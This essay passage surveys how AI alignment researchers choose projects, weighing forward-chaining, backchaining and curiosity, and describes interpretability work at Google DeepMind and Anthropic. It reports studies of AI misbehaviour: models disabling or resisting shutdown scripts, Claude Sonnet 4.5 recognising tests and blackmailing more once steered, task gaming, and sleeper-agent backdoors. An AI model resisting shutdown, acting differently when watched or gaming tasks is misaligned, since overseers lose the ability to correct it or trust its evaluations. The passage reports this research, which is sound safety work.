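Perez also thinks the method suits conceptual research less well. One example is work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. Researchers have to decide which flaw is worth demonstrating before they build one, and they can't settle that by experiment. Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about this, which helped lead to their work on sleeper agents, which are models with backdoors. If the aim is to influence policy, Perez would ask people who know policymakers what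 kind of demonstration would interest those policymakers.

His other main exception is junior researchers. He said a purely bottom-up approach would probably be less effective for them unless a mentor gave them a good direction or told them whether their own was well motivated. He also advised most of them against splitting their time between projects. By his rough estimate, a new researcher needs about 20 hours a week to keep up with the papers, meetings and code, so 20 hours of work produces almost nothing and 30 hours produces about ten hours of progress. They can still compare alternatives by talking to people and writing short proposals.

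Programmes for new researchers now work much like this. MATS's *Anthropic* page describes a group of mentors, including Perez, who present projects to the programme's fellows. The fellows have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. The mentors want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". In Anthropic's own four-month fellowship, mentors also propose the ideas. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from it. In both programmes the newcomer works forward from a question that a more experienced mentor has already judged worth asking, though the mentor may have reached it by backchaining.

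### Wentworth's objection

In a comment under Perez's interview, John Wentworth wrote that he would not hold Perez up as an example of someone who chooses good projects. He summarised Perez's method as forward-chaining from what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected this to produce publications reliably but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact". He argued that someone else would probably have done something similar, and that the results were unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

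Perez replied with caveats he thought he should have included in the interview. He said that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He uses the approach partly because he thinks some existing research agendas are at least somewhat promising but have too few people carrying them out. Someone who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one of them. In his view, anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising, or already get more work than they deserve, should use a different approach. He added that he was excited about backchaining too, and suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed about whether alignment research was held back more by a lack of ideas or a lack of execution.

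When Wentworth claims that someone else would have done the work, he assumes there are enough other people to do it. Perez told his interviewers that when another group seems to be working on the same thing, it almost always turns out to have a different problem or angle. If he is right, a project he drops may go undone for some time. But Perez's own stories partly support Wentworth. At DeepMind, a colleague suggested generating the questions with a language model, an idea Perez said now sounds obvious. Someone would probably have tried it before long, so he mainly gained time.

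The value of that time depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Suppose an agenda needs eight good projects and the field completes two a year. The agenda will take four years, or two if someone doubles the pace. If dangerous systems arrive in three years, the extra work determines whether the agenda is finished in time. If they arrive in five, it would have been finished anyway. If they arrive in one, it won't be finished at either pace, although the partial results may still help.

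The more serious part of Wentworth's objection is that none of this matters if the agenda is a bad one. He believes that most of the field is streetlighting, in which case faster work only produces more papers on the wrong problems. Perez has to assume that some agendas are good and that his method will lead him to them. The second assumption looks weaker, because he said that he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment and that it helps to be at Anthropic, where the people around him are drawn to interesting problems. If those people are wrong about what matters, his method gives him few ways to find out.

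Still, "basically zero" seems too strong as a prediction about fast experimental work in general. Anthropic reports that one of its fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. The company made this a key component of the safeguards on some of its released models, so the work did change how people build AI. But Perez chose jailbreak prevention from the top down, so the example is better evidence for running experiments quickly than for letting easy experiments determine the topic. The fellowship's publication rate doesn't settle the question either, since Wentworth expected the method to produce publications.

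### Quick feedback on conceptual work

Since the interview, Perez has helped build something closer to a feedback loop for the conceptual work he had treated as an exception. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines conceptual questions as ones people can make progress on by debating arguments, even though nobody has access to the right answer or an agreed method for finding it. Many questions about the risks of future AI are like this. The paper proposes rating individual arguments, since people can often agree that an objection is good without agreeing on the conclusion.

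One example in the dataset is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this almost no credit, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic points out that the second premise covers her beliefs about what people ought to do, so it brings in the "ought" that the proof was supposed to derive. The raters could give this objection nearly full marks without deciding whether morality can be derived from facts, and they did.

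By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 rated arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests to measure how well AI models handle such questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. A researcher who wants to improve this kind of reasoning can now try a change and measure the result, which is how Perez likes to work. But most of the index measures how closely a model matches human ratings, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a rising score could mean better reasoning or just closer agreement with her.

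Cooper and colleagues give a top-down reason for building the index. They argue that whether people deal with AI risks in time may depend on how soon AI can help, and that much of the work is conceptual. They also cite a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that AI agents are exceptionally strong on problems where it is easy to check progress and try many approaches. These are also the problems best suited to Perez's method. Anthropic has already had Claude run its own training experiments to improve other models' scores on alignment benchmarks.

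This means trials require even less effort from a forward-chainer. It also strengthens Wentworth's argument that someone else would have done the work, because an AI agent may be able to do it. Models were worse at choosing between projects. On the clearer comparisons that Baig and colleagues kept for their benchmark, the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts. Most of the other models did no better than chance.

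## The case for following scientific curiosity

Perez and Wentworth disagree about where research should start, but both would defend a project by saying how it helps with alignment. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks asking for this defence can do harm. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they now choose projects by how useful they are likely to be for safety, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Ngo commented that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and what will be useful in ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions, which he thought often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths.

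He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do so before having the theory, and finally doing so while limited to plans that should work within ten years. A backward chain is limited to steps that someone can already describe. A person in 1650 who wanted to put a satellite into orbit could have written down "understand motion better", but not the idea they needed, which was that the force pulling an apple to the ground also holds the moon in its orbit.

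Newton's example shows that a great discovery doesn't require a theory of change. It is much weaker evidence that curiosity usually leads to such discoveries, because people remember his mechanics and forget the years he spent on alchemy. Newton also didn't need to finish by a particular date.

### Galileo's telescope

Interpretability researcher David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers Nanda with a story about Galileo. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own, and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships that were invisible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to look for, and found moons around Jupiter.

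A reader objected that this made Galileo's curiosity sound idle. Galileo had long struggled with the great questions of his time, including whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited the post. Another reader suggested that Galileo was curious about the planets because he could now hope for definite answers.

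With these corrections, the story partly resembles Perez's method, since a new tool had suddenly made some questions easy to investigate. But the easiest and best-paid use of the telescope was looking for ships. Galileo pointed it at the sky because he knew which question was worth asking. Researchers call this ability research taste. It is a trained sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, and it is hard to put into rules.

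A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* takes a position very close to Ngo's. The reviewer found Wentworth's account of streetlighting insightful but called his frame "implicitly backchainy" because he tells researchers to confront the problem without flinching. The reviewer thought that people with sufficiently developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem. The reviewer also thought it somewhat counterproductive to define alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem, when it could aim at deep scientific understanding.

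Ngo has applied this to his own giving. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he reported about $460,000 in donations, $360,000 of it his own money. He had stopped thinking of himself as giving on behalf of the AI safety community and wanted to bet on his own research taste. He reasoned that he controls only a small part of the community's money and has unusual views that he spent a long time developing. This makes sense for one donor among many, but others can't easily check whether his taste is good, given how little the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about proposals.

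### The dispute over "marginalist" work

Most of Ngo's comment was about other parts of AI safety. He thought many researchers of his generation had a "marginalist" mindset and no longer aspired to work that could solve misalignment. His examples included evaluations, forecasting, frightening demonstrations, and policies such as SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spends most of his time on cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt and on persuading them to spend slightly more. It looked to Ngo as if everyone had given up. He thought older researchers who had given up on understanding intelligence at least knew what they had abandoned, but he worried that the next generation wouldn't.

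Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people think marginal work can reduce the risk substantially. He wrote that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from such work, so anyone who thinks it can succeed should generally prefer it. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but did expect major reductions in risk. Seat belts, similarly, save many lives although nobody has solved car crashes. A complete change of paradigm might reduce the risk from AI even more, or it might waste a great deal of time.

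Shah also denied that the work lacked ambition. He thought that either AI control or monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers could be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was surprised to find his scenarios on Ngo's list, because he considered them ambitious plans for solving nearly all the problems. Ngo replied that he had a high bar for ambition in politics, by which he meant trying to change the system itself.

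Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist", which he said had mixed up two complaints. One was that some people no longer try to make models more aligned and mainly hope to influence politics. The other was that people who do try work like engineers, and he wanted more of them to work like scientists, meaning they would do work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people would know about in advance. His example was models that behave differently when tested. An engineer might look for a fix, but the project could easily drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. A scientific version would presumably explain what happens inside a model when it recognises a test, well enough to predict whether a fix will keep working.

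Shah accepted the distinction but pointed out that "engineering" now covered a great deal of academic work that most people would call science. He still thought most progress came from engineering in this broad sense. The history of technology doesn't settle whether he was right. One commenter on *What Just Happened*, Ngo's later and longer version of the argument, noted that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat.

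Ngo and Shah mainly disagree about whether engineering work can be expected to help at all. Ngo believes that people's contributions are reliably good only if they are attempting something principled, though he does not believe that everyone will die unless somebody first understands intelligence. The only parts of AI safety that met this standard, he thought, were interpretability that studies a model's inner mechanisms and agent foundations, the kind of mathematical work that MIRI pioneered. He couldn't tell whether most of the rest was good, bad or neutral on balance. Shah replied that almost any action can backfire, and that he would give any part of the field at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but he still expected the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

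Shah found Ngo's position especially odd because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Shah thinks the chance of success in complex situations tends to follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. On such a curve, an improvement that raises a 50 per cent chance to 55 per cent would raise a 5 per cent chance only to about 6 per cent. Someone who is almost certain of disaster therefore has a reason to gamble on a breakthrough, while someone who puts the chance of success near 50 per cent should be able to find many ordinary improvements worth making.

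Ngo could accept this arithmetic if he thought people were very bad at telling which changes are improvements. Shah considered such a view rather exotic but allowed that Ngo might hold it, and it seems close to what Ngo believes. In *What Just Happened* he argues that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than AI's capabilities and mostly did the opposite. He expects scientific theories to be more dependable because the best ones keep working far outside the conditions in which people developed them. Without such a theory, he thinks, a researcher will affect the arrival of superintelligence mostly through side effects that are hard to predict.

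### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who writes on LessWrong, agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important discoveries. But he asked whether it had also got humanity into its current trouble with AI, since curiosity seemed to have driven most AI progress until commercial incentives recently took over. He hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, partly because of what he calls illegible safety problems, which the people deciding whether to release a system are unlikely to notice or understand. A researcher who enjoys solving the more obvious problems could make a system look safe to release while the illegible ones remain. Dai wondered whether even his own early interest in cryptocurrency had done more harm than good.

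Ngo answered that early AI researchers really had been trying to understand cognition. He thought deep learning, and especially the push to make models larger, had paused that effort in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past, so he suggested a test. If he was right, one reason researchers avoided deep learning should have been the criticism that it gave no insight into cognition. He hadn't checked whether this was so. Leo Gao remembers language researchers dismissing neural networks for that reason, which fits the prediction but is only one recollection.

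Even if Ngo is right about who built today's systems, a successful theory of intelligence might help people build more powerful ones. One reader of *What Just Happened* objected that scientific insights could speed up AI more than engineering tricks do, because they apply more widely. Another thought the odds of a major scientific advance being better early than late were perhaps 55 to 45, or 60 to 40 at best, and contrasted atomic physics with the tinkering that produced penicillin and better crops. Ngo said he had intuitions about why conceptual progress would help alignment much more than capabilities, but admitted "a deep gap" in his argument. This is a serious weakness, because his case for science depends on science being more reliably good than the alternatives.

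Dai's alternative has problems too. He thinks good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, because the world changes too fast for people to rely on fixed habits or virtues. Ngo asked him for cases where such reasoning had made things go well. Dai found it hard to think of really good ones and said this was because people are very bad at it. He suggested the influence of economics on government policy and of game theory on nuclear deterrence. He thought other approaches had probably worked better in the past, when the world changed more slowly and people had more chances to learn from their mistakes. Ngo found economics the most convincing example, but added that if people are so bad at this kind of reasoning, they should prefer strategies that need less of it.

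### Robots in a maze

The best-known formal support for setting goals aside comes from computer experiments. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that could steer a robot through a maze. Their program gave each network a fixed time to drive the robot, scored the result, and bred new networks from those with the highest scores. They compared two scoring rules:

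- **Objective search** gave a higher score the closer the robot finished to the goal.
- **Novelty search** gave a higher score the further the robot finished from where others had finished. The score was (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*), the average squared distance between its final position *x* and the *k* nearest final positions *μᵢ* of other robots, including some from earlier in the search. The goal played no part in the score, although the program checked whether each robot had reached it.

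As a control, they also ran the program with random scores. The numbers of runs that produced a successful robot were:

| Maze | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal. To get out of one, a robot must first move away from the goal, and objective search discards networks that do this because their scores are lower. Under novelty search, many robots soon finish in the dead ends, so finishing there again gets a low score, and the search keeps networks that go somewhere else. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, objective search needed about three times as many attempts as novelty search. Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage for novelty search when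 they evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Robots walked 4.04 metres on average with controllers from novelty search, compared with 2.88 metres with those from objective search.

Alignment research may well have dead ends of this kind. A model that learns to recognise safety tests will score better on them without becoming any safer, and researchers who follow the scores will think they are making progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly criticises judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks. Methods that look inside a model are then compared with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so researchers continue only the work that performs better, whether or not it has produced any understanding.

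But the designers built the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result doesn't show how often research is like it. Novelty search also needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve it, far more than any field could make if each attempt were a research project. The program could recognise success as soon as a robot reached the goal, and no wrong turn in the maze could hurt anyone, but alignment researchers have neither advantage.

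The open maze is probably a closer match for research, where there are always more new things to study. With two walls removed, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search almost always failed there, and objective search did no better. A curious scientist has an advantage over both programs because taste can rule out most of the topics that are new but unproductive. Even in the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley had to decide what counted as new. When they counted only new distances from the goal and ignored where in the maze the robot was, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs.

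Objective search is also a poor model of backchaining. It rewards whatever currently looks closest to the goal, whereas a backchainer with a map of the maze would trace the route back from the goal and accept its detours. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against judging research by a simple measure of progress than against planning. However, a backchainer in alignment has no such map. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective, and suggested using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to improve them.

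## Methods that combine the two

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind works back from a good outcome to decide which problems matter, then works forward from experiments on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that Ngo criticised, explains why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and how they now choose projects. They ultimately want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive safely. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, and the team had found it easy to do research that felt like progress but wasn't.

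Some researchers set two intermediate goals on the way to their final aim. The first, called a "North Star", is a capability that would bring them closer to that aim, such as being able to find hidden goals in future AI systems. The second is a proxy task, which they can measure on a model that exists today to track progress towards the North Star. For hidden goals, one group can train a model to pursue a secret aim and see whether researchers who haven't been told the aim can discover it. Researchers need the proxy task to test whether their ideas are true, and the North Star to reduce the risk of collecting true results that don't matter.

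### What makes a good proxy

The team judges a proxy task by whether success would make the researchers more confident that they had moved towards the North Star. As a made-up example, suppose a researcher thinks a new lie detector has a 30 per cent chance of working on future models. Detectors that will work on those models pass today's test 80 per cent of the time, and detectors that won't work pass it 20 per cent of the time. If the new detector passes, the researcher should raise the estimate to 63 per cent.

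But suppose the test contains only lies in which the model first writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that only looks for such admissions will do well, so perhaps 70 per cent of the useless detectors now pass. A pass then raises the estimate only from 30 to 33 per cent. The test still produces a clear score, but the researcher learns almost nothing from it. In practice, nobody knows how often methods that will fail on future models pass today's tests, so choosing a proxy still takes judgement.

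People also disagree about which models to test methods on. One simple way to extract a secret is to make a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. A commenter under the post expected this to stop working as models become smarter and learn to look out for it. The commenter preferred to test methods on a model built to expect the trick. One of the post's authors replied that such models are fine for testing one narrow thing, but that a real model is better wherever it shows the problem naturally. In 2026 Nanda and his co-authors proposed "task gaming" as a natural example. In task gaming, which today's models sometimes do, a model takes actions that look as if they complete a task but don't.

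In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda described choosing a problem as a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows it to what is on the critical path, then to problems that suit interpretability researchers' comparative advantage, and finally to those they can study on today's models. A strict backchainer would object to the last filter, because the most important problem may not be testable yet. Nanda's team accepts this drawback, and when the available proxies are very poor, they usually prefer to wait until models improve.

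After choosing the problem, the team tries the simplest method first. In a companion post, Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that puts a security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether it was scheming or just confused. The team practised on an easier case: while solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it couldn't reconcile two instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining the model's internals. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

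### A focused project

The team calls a project "focused" if it starts from a theory of change and has a proxy task early on. Their main example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which Perez had begun to study with a few quick questions. Developers need to know how aligned future models are, so the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to suppress this problem in a current model that has it.

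Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had the problem badly. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test with 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting files that incriminated the model. The model did nothing misaligned in any of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time its output included a statement that it seemed to be in a test.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector, *v* = *a*(fictional) − *a*(real). They then replaced each activation *h* with *h* − *αv* while the model worked, which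 should push it towards treating the scenario as real. They adjusted *α* by trial and error, because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value makes the model write nonsense.

Researchers tried four vectors built from pairs of prompts and ten built with a more elaborate technique. All fourteen made the model mention testing less often. The most effective vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 8 or 9 per cent, while most of the others left it between 0 and 5 per cent. Ten randomly chosen vectors produced no misaligned actions, so the increase didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

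The perfect score therefore probably depended partly on the model recognising the test. The result doesn't show that the model misbehaves 8 per cent of the time in ordinary use. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also contained something related to good behaviour, or that steering had impaired the model's reasoning. In other tests, steering produced only one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crimes. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original 100 scenarios, so the new model may really have improved.

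*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts this as a case where interpretability researchers fixed a broken evaluation. That is a little generous, since Anthropic concluded that it still needed more realistic tests. But the researchers did discover that a reassuring result was unreliable, without needing to understand how the model recognised tests.

### An exploratory project

Other projects begin with curiosity and get a proxy task later. The team limits how long these projects run and starts them only in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and could help in several ways. Models that reason at length before answering are one such setting, and bad behaviour in models already in public use is another. The team excludes very small language models because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share.

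Within the setting, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, with a pause every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that shows their findings are real. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, or extend the time at most once.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised through MATS, wanted to know what a model learns when its developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and measured how much their predictions differed for each next word or word fragment. The differences were mostly small, but they were large at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered something. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by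 itself. They suspected that the base model could already reconsider and had only to learn when to do it.

They tested this by building a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. Building it was the proxy task, but they thought of it only after forming their hypothesis.

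Choosing the task afterwards makes the test easier to pass, because a researcher can look for a task that suits a favourite finding. The hybrid is good evidence because it could easily have failed. If reasoning training had taught the model entirely new skills, better timing wouldn't have helped the base model much.

The team sometimes starts with a tentative proxy task and changes it after a few days, an approach they often recommend to less experienced researchers. They did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for strange behaviour and found, among other things, a model writing "My trust in reality is fading". They thought the work had been much less productive before they had a North Star in mind.

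Two weeks is very short for basic science. The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. They describe the limit as a point to decide whether to continue, and they are happy for someone to spend several two-week periods trying different approaches to one hard problem. That helps when a problem has many possible approaches, but it helps less when an idea needs a year before anyone can test it.

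### What sparse autoencoders taught the team

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the elaborate technique behind ten of Anthropic's fourteen vectors. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form. A single number in an activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. The SAE learns a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, called features, and approximates each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

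*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant and nearly all the *f* values are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name, such as fictional content.

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind described two quick-to-compute measures of how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works. L0 is the average number of features in use at once, and a lower L0 makes the SAE's approximation easier to interpret. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when that approximation replaces its real activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 10 when researchers blank out the activations, and is 3.35 with the approximation. Loss recovered is then (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3), or 95 per cent.

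The team found new designs that recovered more at the same L0, but nobody knew whether going from 95 to 97 per cent would make an SAE any more useful. A perfect approximation would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

Researchers learned more once they asked what people could do with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools usually worked better, such as steering vectors and probes (small classifiers that use a model's activations directly).

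SAEs were much better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. While studying why models make up facts, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, two other researchers supervised by the team, found features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent answers or claim not to know simple facts. Their search for the features didn't depend on whether the model would answer, so they are less likely to have merely found a way to disrupt its answers.

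The team decided that SAEs were useful, but that the field was putting more work into them than they justified. Google DeepMind (2025) still released a large new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, in the same month as the post. The post also cites the Sonnet 4.5 work as a case where SAEs failed to beat a simple steering vector, but Anthropic's results are more mixed. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer simulated conversations, it singled out two vectors for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour, one from a pair of prompts and the other from an SAE.

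### Lindsey's looser method

The Sonnet 4.5 work, which looks like a focused project only in hindsight, began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They noticed that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey prefers to take an interesting question or behaviour and try everything until he understands it. He finds proxy tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

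He has good reason to be wary of them here. If the researchers had tried to maximise misaligned behaviour, they could have found a vector that simply made the model worse, and the result would not have been evidence about evaluation awareness. They could safely aim to suppress that awareness as long as they only observed the misalignment rate. Even that goal wasn't specific enough, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing any blackmail.

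Christina Lu's project with Lindsey began with an even vaguer question, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot presents to its users. She and her collaborators spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to trick into misbehaving. Under the two-week rule they would have needed several extensions, and the DeepMind team agrees that the project might have produced nothing if it had begun with proxy tasks.

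The DeepMind team thinks access and research taste justify this freedom. Lindsey's team can be among the first to look inside a new frontier model and has access to private training data, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. It also has excellent research taste. A researcher studying an older public model lacks that access and usually lacks that taste, and so needs the time limit more. But it is hard to know in advance who has good taste, and two weeks may not be long enough to find out.

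### Arnold's two-way rule

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site, described a simpler rule for his own plans in a comment under *Alignment is not all you need*, a post in which Dmitry Vaintrob argues against trying to plan the whole route to safe AI. Arnold wants his plans to chain back from the key problems that people ultimately need to solve, and to chain forward through tractable near-term goals with at least passable feedback loops. If those feedback loops don't exist, he tries to invent them.

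Arnold treats these as constraints that a plan has to meet together, because each guards against a different mistake. A theorist working on the hardest parts of alignment may get little or no feedback and stay wrong for years. Someone experimenting on current models gets plenty of feedback, but it may not apply to superintelligent systems, and the work may make AI more capable and so more dangerous. Arnold also tries to release something to outsiders fairly regularly. He plans the current round of work in detail, sketches the rest of the project as concretely as he can, and then imagines how the results would help afterward, expecting to revise all of it.

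A project can satisfy both halves of the rule and still go wrong. The SAE work had a sensible backward chain, since a readable version of any activation would make many interpretability problems easier. It also had quick, numerical feedback, but the numbers didn't show whether the team was getting closer to anything useful. The DeepMind test of a good proxy addresses this problem by checking whether the feedback measures progress toward the goal.

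### When the proxy replaces the goal

The critic who called pragmatic interpretability a trap expects methods that look inside a model to lose to methods that take less effort. The critic thinks research can be judged by how well it helps people understand a model or by how well it changes the model's behaviour, and fears that the second standard will take over because its results are easier to see. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The tool can't show which part of an activation led to a description, and it may describe thoughts that aren't there. The critic advises researchers to commit to one standard or the other.

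*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* identifies part of this danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. The team's main safeguard is to keep asking how progress on the proxy could fail to bring progress on the North Star, and to test methods on different kinds of data. They change the proxy if it stops being a good measure of progress towards the North Star. They also allow proxy tasks that measure understanding. For example, they theorised that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, predicted that removing this direction would make the model comply with harmful requests, and found that it did. Researchers who confirm a surprising prediction in this way have learned something about the model as well as changed its behaviour.

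The team has also held off on research when it lacked a good proxy. In 2025 the team thought it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but didn't know which existing models resembled future ones. Google DeepMind has since released DiffusionGemma, which passes vectors as well as words between the many steps it takes to write a text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines how well people can follow what happens in those steps.

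Some of the team's later work supports the critic's prediction about methods, but not the one about understanding. In a 2026 update, Google DeepMind described training versions of two Gemini models, which had learned only to predict text, to imitate example answers. On tests of misalignment, cheating and refusals, they scored much like the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team hadn't expected this, and now plans to focus more of its safety work on the example answers.

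Removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data often works poorly. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind studied a tendency of Gemini models to doubt that the year is 2026. The team trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from another Gemini model, and the doubt persisted. The answers to 734 of the prompts mentioned a date. Replacing those answers with ones from the training data of Olmo, an openly available model, removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts made almost no difference. The team still doesn't know what in the remaining data carries the behaviour. They learned where it comes from without examining the model's internals, so the project produced understanding with the cheaper methods that the critic expected to do better.

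WorkspaceBench, which Nanda helped create in 2026, addresses the critic's example more directly. Its 3,356 questions test how accurately tools can describe a model's activations in words.

The critic's objection is strongest against the team's view that people should judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by their results on practical tasks. Leo Gao, who still favours such attempts, also wants measurable progress, but he would measure how completely an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, starting with loose standards and tightening them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rates his approach high for robustness to deception and the pragmatic approach medium. A deceptive model might pass every proxy task researchers think of, and only a full account of its workings could rule that out. But the high rating describes what Gao's approach would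 offer if it succeeded. As Barez and colleagues note, most of its results so far come from small, controlled settings, and nobody knows whether they will carry over to the largest models.

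## How the argument applies to careers

Forward-chainers usually protect themselves against failed ideas by making many quick attempts, which is much harder when the choice is a career. A researcher on Nanda's team whose idea leads nowhere may lose only two weeks, but someone who spends six years on a doctorate and finds that nobody needs the work it prepared them for can't try ten others. Careers are also harder for backchainers, because a plan that takes a decade is more likely to go out of date than one that takes a month.

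Skills also compound over a career. An official is more useful in their sixth year at a ministry than in their first because they know who really drafts the rules and whose objections can stop them. Jobs are also limited. Two research groups can run the same experiment, but only one applicant gets a given job, so the counterfactual impact of taking it is the difference between what that person does in it and what the next applicant would have done.

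*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats changing career as a gamble. Its example is a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10 per cent of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for work in AI safety. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that her donations do 20 units of good a year, so six months without a salary means 10 fewer units. In a safety job she would do 30 units a year more than the next applicant, but she would stop donating. A successful move would therefore do 10 more units of good a year, or 50 over five years, and the search is worthwhile if she has more than a 20 per cent chance of finding a job.

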